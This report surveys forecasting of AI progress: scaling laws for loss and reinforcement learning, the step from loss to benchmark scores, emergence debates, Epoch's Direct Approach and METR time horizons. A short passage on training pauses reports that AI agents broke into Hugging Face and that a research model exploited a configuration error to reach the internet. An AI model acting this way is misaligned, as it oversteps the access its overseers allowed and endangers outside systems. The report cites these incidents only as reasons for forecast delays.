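Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, and it closely matched the second half. For a larger, sparse model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extrapolated to 45,000. These extrapolations, by factors of 2 and 2.8, are short compared with those for loss. They also predicted the later part of a run from its earlier part, so the model was already in training, whereas OpenAI used no partial results from GPT-4. Their method can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but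 its success is only weak evidence that extrapolation works for models nobody has started to train.

The S-shaped curve fitted for the longest run gave a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and three repeats of a shorter run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02. An ordinary power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 if the fit left out the first 5,000 hours. The measured pass rate levelled off near 0.65, so the S-shaped curve was much closer. However, its fit considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0 whatever the data.

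A ceiling limits what more compute can achieve with the same recipe. With this run's B of 1.7, the model has made 98% of its total gain at ten times C_mid, so another tenfold increase in compute can add at most the remaining 2%. By comparison, a loss curve with an exponent of 0.154 removes 30% of the excess loss with every tenfold increase. A long-range projection from the S-shaped curve therefore depends almost entirely on A, the ceiling.

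The ceiling is specific to the recipe, so it does not limit reinforcement learning in general. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing the last part of the model's calculation at higher numerical precision. Longer answers and a larger model also raised it. If a developer made changes like these, a later model could score well above 0.645 on the same problems without refuting the original curve.

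Not every recipe followed a predictable curve. The initial one became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the paper claims predictability only for stable recipes. This restriction is not circular, because instability had a separate warning sign, which was that training was cutting off more than 10% of the model's answers for being too long.

Later work casts doubt on how well the ceiling can be estimated in advance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that a run must reach the plateau to identify the ceiling reliably. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the measured scores about equally well. Their predictions diverged beyond the fitted range, and which was more accurate depended on the training run and benchmark. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes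 long, log-linear improvement from reinforcement learning. If the score is a pass rate, this trend must eventually flatten because the score can't exceed 100%, but the early part of a run may not show where.

The choice of score also matters. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that an agent's average reward did not change smoothly with compute, but a rating based on Elo, the chess ranking system, rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The study reports that this rating can be reliably extrapolated by up to a factor of 100. Unlike a pass rate, an Elo rating has no fixed maximum. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that a higher benchmark score can come from a higher ceiling, a faster approach to the old one, or a change in what the benchmark measures. A forecaster who sees only the score can't tell which of these to extrapolate.

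### Missing failures

Loss predictions have succeeded in nearly all published tests, but researchers have more reason to publish a success than a failure. Suppose that half of all advance predictions fail, and that laboratories publish every success but only a fifth of the failures. Then 83% of published predictions would be successes. This report describes roughly four independent tests of loss, and a set of four published predictions would contain only successes about 48% of the time. The published successes alone therefore do not rule out a high failure rate.

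Public preregistration removes much of this bias, because everyone can see if a promised result never appears. Marin's two finished tests therefore deserve more weight than two tests usually would, although both come from a single team that had chosen which recipes to scale up.

Marin has also published notes on a 32-billion-parameter run in which the loss spiked repeatedly, although its trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly. The team eventually added a normalisation step to the architecture and continued from the existing parameters. Marin's retrospective lists other settings that the team switched on partway through because of the spikes. Once the team changed the architecture, a projection for the original recipe could no longer have been tested, although this was not a failed prediction of the final loss.

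Most accounts of failure at the large companies are hearsay. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Dwarkesh repeats what one unnamed person told him, including rumours about models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The rumours are poor evidence about those models, but one of the mechanisms he describes is a real hazard. In the 16-bit format that computers often use to save time, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a program that adds ten thousand ones, one at a time, never gets past 2,048. A small run might never add enough numbers to reach that point, in which case the error would not show up in its losses.

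Companies also have commercial reasons to keep accurate predictions secret. Late in 2026, OpenAI published its recent models' perplexity, a measure calculated directly from loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The newsletter welcomes the release but points out that such figures are hard to compare because models differ in their training data and in how they divide text into tokens. Readers also can't use measured losses to test a scaling law unless the company publishes the compute used for each model and the loss it had predicted beforehand.

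### How far the record reaches

With a fixed recipe and careful tuning, the record supports projecting loss over one to two and a half orders of magnitude of compute, with errors below 1%. For language models, the published error figures come from runs of up to 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 suggests that loss can be projected over four orders of magnitude, but it is a single case with no published error. There is no comparable record for reinforcement learning of language models, since the longest run tested a projection over only a doubling of compute within that same run.

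These distances are measured from the largest run in the fit. A laboratory planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would need a ladder of smaller runs reaching about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to stay within Delphi's factor of 300. An outsider would have to extrapolate by a factor of 1,000 to get from Delphi's largest run to 10^26 FLOP. The factor is only about 40 from Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, but that projection would apply to Marin's recipe and not to another laboratory's.

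## From training loss to abilities

A developer who pays for a larger model usually wants it to write better programs or answer more questions correctly. A projected loss of 1.81 gives no direct information about either. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a test text, and most of them have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to a mathematical proof, and a larger model halves the loss on those tokens, from 2 to 1. That improvement lowers its overall loss by only 0.001. Marin's forecast for Delphi was accurate to within 0.2%, but 0.2% of a loss of 2 is 0.004, four times the effect of the improvement. Even a very accurate projection of loss can therefore miss a large change in what a model can do.

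### The two-step method

Forecasters often predict benchmark scores in two steps. They project a loss from compute, then convert the loss into a score with a second curve, fitted to existing models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method to predict the scores of its largest Llama 3 language model, with 405 billion parameters, before training it. The planned training run needed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of Meta's scaling runs. Those runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP.

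For the first step, Meta measured the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions and fitted a linear trend against training compute. Unlike the loss on general text, this loss leaves out tokens unrelated to the task. For the second step, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve relating the loss on the answers to accuracy. The curve is S-shaped because weak models score about as well as guessing and strong ones can't score above 100%. Meta included its older Llama 2 models in the second fit because some of them were trained with more compute than the models in the scaling runs.

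The published example is ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta reports that the forecast slightly underestimated the large model's accuracy, but does not say by how much. A good forecast on one benchmark is little evidence that the method would work on others. The second step also extrapolated much less than the first. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the new model used only about 45 times as much compute.

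In another of Meta's experiments, a result from a small model did not carry over to a large one. Late in training, Meta gave its models practice problems from two sets of math questions, GSM8k and MATH. The model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24.0% on new questions from GSM8k and by 6.4% on new questions from MATH, but the improvement in the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Meta suggests that the large model already reasoned well enough without the practice.

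### How many tasks follow a simple curve

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) found that a model's average error over many tasks was predictable but that predictions for individual tasks were much noisier. Errors partly cancel when averaged, so if the predictions for 46 tasks were each off by about 5 percentage points in unrelated directions, the predicted average would typically be off by only 0.7 points. But someone who wants to know whether a model can find faults in software can't use an average that also includes trivia and reading comprehension.

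Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 individual tasks in that study. They looked for tasks on which the scores closely followed a relation such as:

y = a·e^(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is a measure of the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The score is then a straight-line function of e^(c·x), which makes it easy to extrapolate. They found a close fit for 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

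- tasks on which models got worse as the loss improved
- tasks on which the scores changed direction
- tasks with very noisy scores
- tasks with no clear trend
- "breakthrough" tasks, on which an S-shaped curve described the scores better

Lourie and colleagues state no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher might count a few more or fewer tasks. The 39% is the share of tasks on which a curve closely fitted the existing models, not the share on which an extrapolation succeeded. A task with a good fit could still depart from its curve in later models. A breakthrough task might be predictable with the S-shaped curve that Meta used, provided some of the fitted models are already well up the slope.

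Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers test the models. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The first study used fewer answer choices, and the two also differed in their prompts and models. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the second study found no trend over its narrow range of losses, but there was one over the first study's wider range. For another task, which Lourie and colleagues left out of their analysis, at least some of the first study's experiments used testing software with a wrong answer key. Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement could make more tasks predictable.

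### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Breakthrough tasks are at the centre of a dispute about emergent abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Reported examples include following logical arguments and recognising figures of speech. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this definition too broad, because by the same standard almost every human ability emerges at some point in childhood. They prefer two criteria from a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues. The ability must jump from almost undetectable to nearly perfect, and it must be hard to predict when.

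Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps mostly come from the choice of score. GPT models seemed to learn arithmetic suddenly when the score counted only completely correct answers. The jump disappeared when the score was the number of token edits needed to correct the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image models just by choosing a suitable score.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10. The last column of the table also assumes that the loss on these tokens, −ln p, falls as a power law of compute with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor.

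| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Compute, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.11 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 530 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 | 1.3 million |

The model in the first row gets half the tokens right, but it would usually score zero on a test of 100 such questions. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the model could not do the task at all. Even a model with an accuracy of 0.99 per token has only a 37% chance of getting a 100-token answer fully correct.

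However, all-or-nothing scoring does not make the score rise abruptly with compute. In this example, raising the score from almost nothing to about a third takes a 530-fold increase in compute. A longer answer delays the rise but does not shorten it, because the loss must fall by the same factor to raise the score from 0.001 to 0.90, whatever the answer's length. If a score rose that much between two models that differed only tenfold in compute, all-or-nothing scoring could account for it only if the loss on the answers was also falling unusually fast.

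All-or-nothing scoring is often right for the user, since a program with one wrong token may not run. If accuracy per token can be extrapolated, a forecaster can raise the extrapolated value to the tenth power to predict the all-or-nothing score on a ten-token answer. OpenAI relied on a similar idea when it predicted GPT-4's coding performance by extrapolating the logarithm of the pass rate.

Changing the score does not remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Rosie Zhao and others in which some improvements remain "stubbornly emergent". Michaud and colleagues' experiment with artificial puzzles showed that smooth progress in the loss does not rule out such cases. All-or-nothing scoring also does not explain why models get worse at some tasks as they grow, because p^10 rises whenever p does.

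### Why multiple-choice scores are noisy

Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, and testing software often marks the model correct if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) cites another paper by Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) for the point that accuracy is calculated in several steps that weaken its statistical relation to compute. One of these steps is the comparison with the wrong answers.

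Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most popular wrong answer 0.15, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers will change. A larger model could score worse if, for example, a wrong answer is a common misconception, because a model that predicts human writing better may also give that answer more probability.

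A model's loss on the correct answers can also improve while its accuracy does not. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with Mamba, a non-transformer architecture. One series never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers followed a smooth curve. A forecaster could extrapolate that loss without knowing when accuracy would begin to rise. Meta could use older, larger models to find where the rise occurs, but a developer at the frontier may have no larger models to use.

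### When equal loss means equal ability

A loss is also hard to convert into a score because the relation between them depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, both groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which collection seemed better. In both tests, the models and their answers stayed the same when the text used to measure loss changed. RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so models trained on it probably predict code well without being correspondingly better at everyday reasoning.

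Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied the influence of training data more systematically, using over 6,000 saved models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and fitted this curve:

L_answers = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_answers

The two E terms are the irreducible losses on the text and on the answers for models trained on that data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually had a small effect. Changing the model size, learning rate or passage length had almost none.

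The table gives results for four models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages chosen for their educational content.

| Architecture | Training text | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on correct answers, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
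| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on text, but their losses on the answers differ by 0.74. With the same training text, changing the architecture made a difference of at most 0.16. The match between architectures is only approximate, however. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss, 2.90, on new text from that collection, but their losses on the correct answers to the easier ARC questions are 5.73 and 5.27.

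These results concern losses on correct answers, so they do not establish that the models get the same number of questions right. In their 2026 experiments with small models, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against training loss for the two positions of the normalisation layers, on several tasks easy enough for small models to have some success. Both designs followed a common trend, which they call the perplexity–capability correspondence, and they say that it breaks when the training data change. Another possible exception is a training method that Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention, which makes a network deeper in stages and changes how loss translates into accuracy.

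The correspondence between loss and abilities helps a developer choose between two designs trained on the same data. If one design reaches every loss with less compute, it should also reach every ability with less compute, and the developer does not need to know in advance what those abilities are. The correspondence is much less useful for projecting the abilities of a larger model. If no existing model has a loss of 1.81, the correspondence implies that two future models with that loss would have similar abilities, but not what those abilities would be. The developer would still have to extrapolate the relation between loss and score. The larger run may also need different data, in which case the correspondence would give no reason to expect the old relation to hold.

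The Llama 2 models that Meta used had different training data, but this problem affects Meta's method less because it related the models' accuracy to their loss on the answers, not to their loss on general text. The shifts that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found are in the relation between those two losses. Meta still had to assume that models with the same loss on the right answers assign similar probabilities to the wrong ones.

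### Predicting scores from more than the loss

Two recent methods replace the average loss with more detailed information. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's written solution to a problem and record the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the steps before it. Patel and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate 80 measures, called proxy metrics. One is the share of tokens for which the expert's choice was among the model's five most probable, with more weight on common tokens. Such a measure can vary between small models even if they all score zero on the task, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

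They first used the measures to rank 18 existing models on six difficult reasoning benchmarks. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters and came from several developers, so their training data differed. Ranking the models by loss on web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 with their actual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A combination of proxy metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks they had not used to choose the combination, although they had used some of the models to choose it.

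The forecasting test used saved versions of one model with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-3-7B. Curves fitted to its first 80,000 training steps predicted its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute alone. But proxy metrics gave the best prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, they were off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exact.

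Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, train a neural network to forecast a model's task scores. They trained it on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. The network takes a new model's scores from the first 20% of its training, along with the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. It also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on one that was not a pure transformer.

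Hu and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves that convert average loss into accuracy. They gave these curves the model's true loss at each later point, so all the error came from the second step of the two-step method, converting loss into accuracy. The average error was still 3.56 points. On the models least like those used in the fit, the error was about four times as large as on repeats of familiar runs. So even a perfect scaling law for loss would leave much of the uncertainty about scores.

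| Method | What it predicted | Increase in compute | Average error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step method, Llama 3 | One benchmark, for a larger model | 3,800 times | No figure published |
| Proxy metrics | Ten benchmarks, later in the same run | 18 times | 2.4 points |
| Neural forecaster | 66 tasks, later in the same runs | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points |

Both new methods predict the later part of a run from its earlier part. Patel and colleagues say it is unknown whether their curves hold across model sizes. About 90% of the improvement Hu and colleagues found came from using a flexible network that takes the model's earlier scores as input, and about 10% came from the detailed probabilities. A model whose training has not started has no earlier scores, so these methods have the same limitation as the curves Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues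 tested only classification tasks, in which the model chooses between given answers, and Patel and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

### Can a claim about new abilities be refuted?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of compute, which would be refuted if loss stopped falling. The strong version adds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that the strong version is unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model has no new abilities, a supporter can still expect them from the next one. They consider the weak version uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss mainly because of its supposed connection with abilities.

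Their verdict on the strong version depends on making unpredictability part of the definition of emergence. On that definition, correctly predicting that an ability will appear at a certain scale shows that the ability was not emergent, so no successful prediction could support the hypothesis. Without this condition, a supporter can make a falsifiable claim. For example, a laboratory could publish 200 programming problems and predict that a model with a loss of 1.81 will solve at least 100 of them, while models with a loss above 1.90 will solve fewer than 10. The prediction fails if the first model solves only 60 or if a model with a loss above 1.90 solves 40.

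The laboratory does not have to say which ability will appear. It could list 50 tasks and predict that scores on at least ten of them will rise from below 5% to above 50% within a tenfold increase in compute. A claim that scores are unpredictable can also be tested if it concerns a particular method. For example, the claim that S-shaped curves fitted to models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP can't predict these scores to within 10 points is wrong if the curves repeatedly do so. But no result can refute the claim that some new ability will appear at some scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call for exact predictions, registered in advance, so they would presumably welcome these more specific versions.

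A claim can be falsifiable without being well supported. If small models show no progress on the 200 problems by any measure, the threshold of 100 is a guess, like a prediction about Tooley's particles X and Y.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in language models. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is evidence that the tests measure something general. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider IQ scores for language models, such as the 150 that commentators have given GPT-4, meaningless because the models' results lack the correlations that give such scores their meaning in humans. Similarly, a model might solve all 200 programming problems and still be poor at maintaining a large program. To measure that ability, a laboratory could test the model on faults that its engineers fixed after the model's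 training data were collected.

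## From a conditional projection to a dated forecast

Suppose a developer knew that a 700-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 1.81 and could solve half of a set of hard programming problems. The developer still wouldn't know when anyone would train it. To get a date, a forecaster has to add several premises:

- Developers will have enough money, chips and electricity for the run by then.
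- They will have enough suitable training data.
- The recipe will stay the same or improve at a known rate.
- Somebody will choose to spend those resources on this run.

### How growth rates set the date

Suppose a planned model needs k times the compute of today's largest run. The largest run grows by a factor of g each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of a each year. The wait in years is then

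ln k / (ln g + ln a)

The table applies this to a model that needs 100 times as much compute.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Yearly gain from better methods | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.7 years |
| 5 times | None | 2.9 years |
| 2 times | 3 times | 2.6 years |
| 2 times | None | 6.6 years |

Every row uses the same scaling law, but the dates differ by up to five years. By comparison, making up for a 1% error in loss at 100 times Chinchilla's compute would require 2.4 times as much compute, which would take about six months to reach if compute grew fivefold a year.

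*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the fivefold rate for the most compute-intensive models. Whether such growth can continue depends partly on how fast companies can build data centres. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. If these were Nvidia's H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would need 140 megawatts. The run would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. A company can own enough chips for a run and still have good reasons not to make it. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and test new methods, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and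 Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of the company's compute in 2024.

### Leaving the projected path

Until 2025, OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The change came from reinforcement learning. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the training that follows. Around September 2024, they found ways to improve performance much more in the later stage. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match one with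 $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. Applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

A forecast that OpenAI would use 10^27 FLOP for its next generation by 2025 would have been wrong, even though GPT-5 did not refute any scaling law for loss. A forecaster also had to choose the right trend to extrapolate. Fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied compute by about 56 in the two and a half years after GPT-4. The largest runs grew at about that rate, but most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

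Developers can also stop for safety reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because the model might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so partly because its AI agents had earlier broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller runs and product work continued.

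OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

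Pauses this short hardly affect a forecast for 2030, but they show that its premises can depend on each other. OpenAI slowed Astra partly because of what Astra might be able to do, so a projection that a system will be very capable can be a reason to expect a delay. Promises to pause are poor evidence that a company will pause, because companies can withdraw them. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

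### Epoch's Direct Approach

The most explicit attempt to turn a scaling law into a date is the Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) developed at Epoch in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They wanted to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They assume that a model is at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its text from the expert's. On that assumption, a model that could write scientific papers indistinguishable from real ones could do science.

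The method starts from the excess loss, L − E. If the irreducible loss E is the true entropy of human text, this excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a person, not the model, wrote it. The judge starts with even odds and reads until they reach 9 to 1 either way, or 90% confidence. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, and the judge will be right nine times out of ten, so the evidence at the end averages 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76, in the right direction. The judge therefore needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens.

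Human judges use evidence less efficiently, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a slowdown factor s:

tokens needed ≈ 1.76·s/(L − E)

In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the median value of s is 53, based on a poll of Epoch's staff. Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need seven tokens and a human about 370, or roughly a page of text.

A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. To pass for human over that length, a model would need to get its excess loss down to about 0.017. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, that would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, 35 million times Chinchilla's compute. The best use of that compute would be to train a model with about 80 trillion parameters on 41 quadrillion tokens. That is about 11,000 times as much text as Liu and colleagues had left after removing near-duplicates from their English web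 data, so the calculation assumes that developers will find some substitute for fresh human text.

Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound, because a system might transform science without imitating scientists. For example, a program can play excellent Go in a style that is clearly not human.

To get a date, Epoch AI adds a simple economic model. It calculates "effective compute" by multiplying projected spending on the largest training run by the compute a dollar will buy and the expected gain from better methods. The model repeats this calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has passed the required level by then. Spending can't grow forever, so the model caps it at a share of the world economy, with an 80% range from 0.0137% to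 1.46%. To estimate the gain from better methods, Epoch AI starts with past progress in computer vision, about 2.5 times a year, and adjusts it by a factor from another internal poll.

### How much the answer depends on guesses

Doubling the number of tokens requires halving the excess loss, which takes about 90 times as much compute. Small changes in the judge's assumed skill therefore greatly change the compute required. Epoch AI's range for the slowdown factor runs from about 10 (the 15th percentile) to 290 (the 85th), and the compute required at the two ends differs by a factor of nearly four billion.

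The effect on the date is smaller because the model expects compute to grow exponentially, but it is still large. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tried several inputs in the interactive model in 2024:

| Change to the inputs | Median year for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's own values) | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor probably between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| Text must pass for human over ten times the length | 2057 |
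| Slowdown factor probably between 2 and 5 | 2076 |

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to replace the guess with a measurement. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. Researchers could then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need.

The forecast also depends on the constants of the scaling law. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated new constants by refitting Hoffmann and colleagues' data, and Convergence Analysis used them in a separate version of the model. The median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the compute required fell from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

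Spending and methods can matter even more. In 2022, forecasters in a tournament called XPT predicted several of the model's inputs. The model gave a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070 using the experts' predictions, and 53% using those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these results with the result from Epoch AI's own inputs of May 2023, which was 70% by 2050. The post attributes most of the gap to different expectations about spending growth and progress in methods, not to the scaling law.

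In a survey question directly about transformative AI by 2070, the tournament's experts gave it only a 16% chance and its superforecasters 3.75%. They may have doubted that the scaling law would continue, or that human-like text would be enough. Their answers may also have been inconsistent.

### Objections and later status

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that the irreducible loss is only the lowest loss that one architecture can reach on one dataset, and need not be the entropy of text. This is a serious problem because the example's target loss is only 0.017 above the fitted irreducible loss, E, and the standard error of E in the refit is 0.03, nearly twice that gap. If the true entropy were 0.03 below E, the model in the example would pass for human over about 2,000 tokens instead of 5,600.

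Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but questioned several of its simplifications. The slowdown factor accounts for human judges being slow, but not for their sometimes taking evidence to point the wrong way. A model's text might also look human nearly all the time but occasionally contain an obvious mistake that immediately identifies it as machine-written, as badly drawn hands once did for AI images. The mathematics also assumes that a long enough sample of text is representative of the whole, which may not be true of papers that report new discoveries. Sempere suggested describing the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute.

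Barnett, who originated the method, was also cautious about it. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he called it very speculative and said that it would most likely prove useless for forecasting. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, he estimated the compute required at about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, give or take three orders of magnitude.

The model's median year was 2036 in May 2023 and 2033 a year later, when Convergence Analysis used the model. Epoch AI's page now gives 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030. Its list of updates includes new assumptions about spending and methods, an adjustment for the upper bound and several corrected errors, but no new scaling law. Epoch AI switched off the interactive controls in March 2024 and says the output does not represent its authors' overall view. The 2029 median is therefore best read as what certain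 trends would imply if they continued.

### Curves over time

Other forecasts skip the scaling law and extrapolate ability directly from the calendar. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every T days, then after t days it is

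H(t) = H₀·2^(t/T)

This trend differs from a scaling law because time itself does not improve a model. The date stands in for everything that changed over the period, including compute, methods, data and investment. Suppose horizons depend only on effective compute, which has grown 15-fold a year because training runs grew fivefold and methods improved threefold. If training runs stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same rate, a doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to about 219 days, even though the relation between effective compute and the horizon had not changed.

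The recent acceleration may have a temporary cause of this kind. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months. After that, it could keep growing at the same rate only if total training compute grew almost as fast.

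The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a broader range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. They estimated these values from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute. They then plotted ability against time and found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year.

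On this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-5 was about a year's progress ahead, although it probably used less training compute. A forecaster who used only compute would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker. Extrapolating the trend over time worked better despite the change in training recipe, but only because new methods happened to arrive about fast enough to continue the trend.

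Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend to about 4.4 units by October 2028. They also found that ability scores predict METR's horizons fairly well, which translates the forecast into tasks of about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

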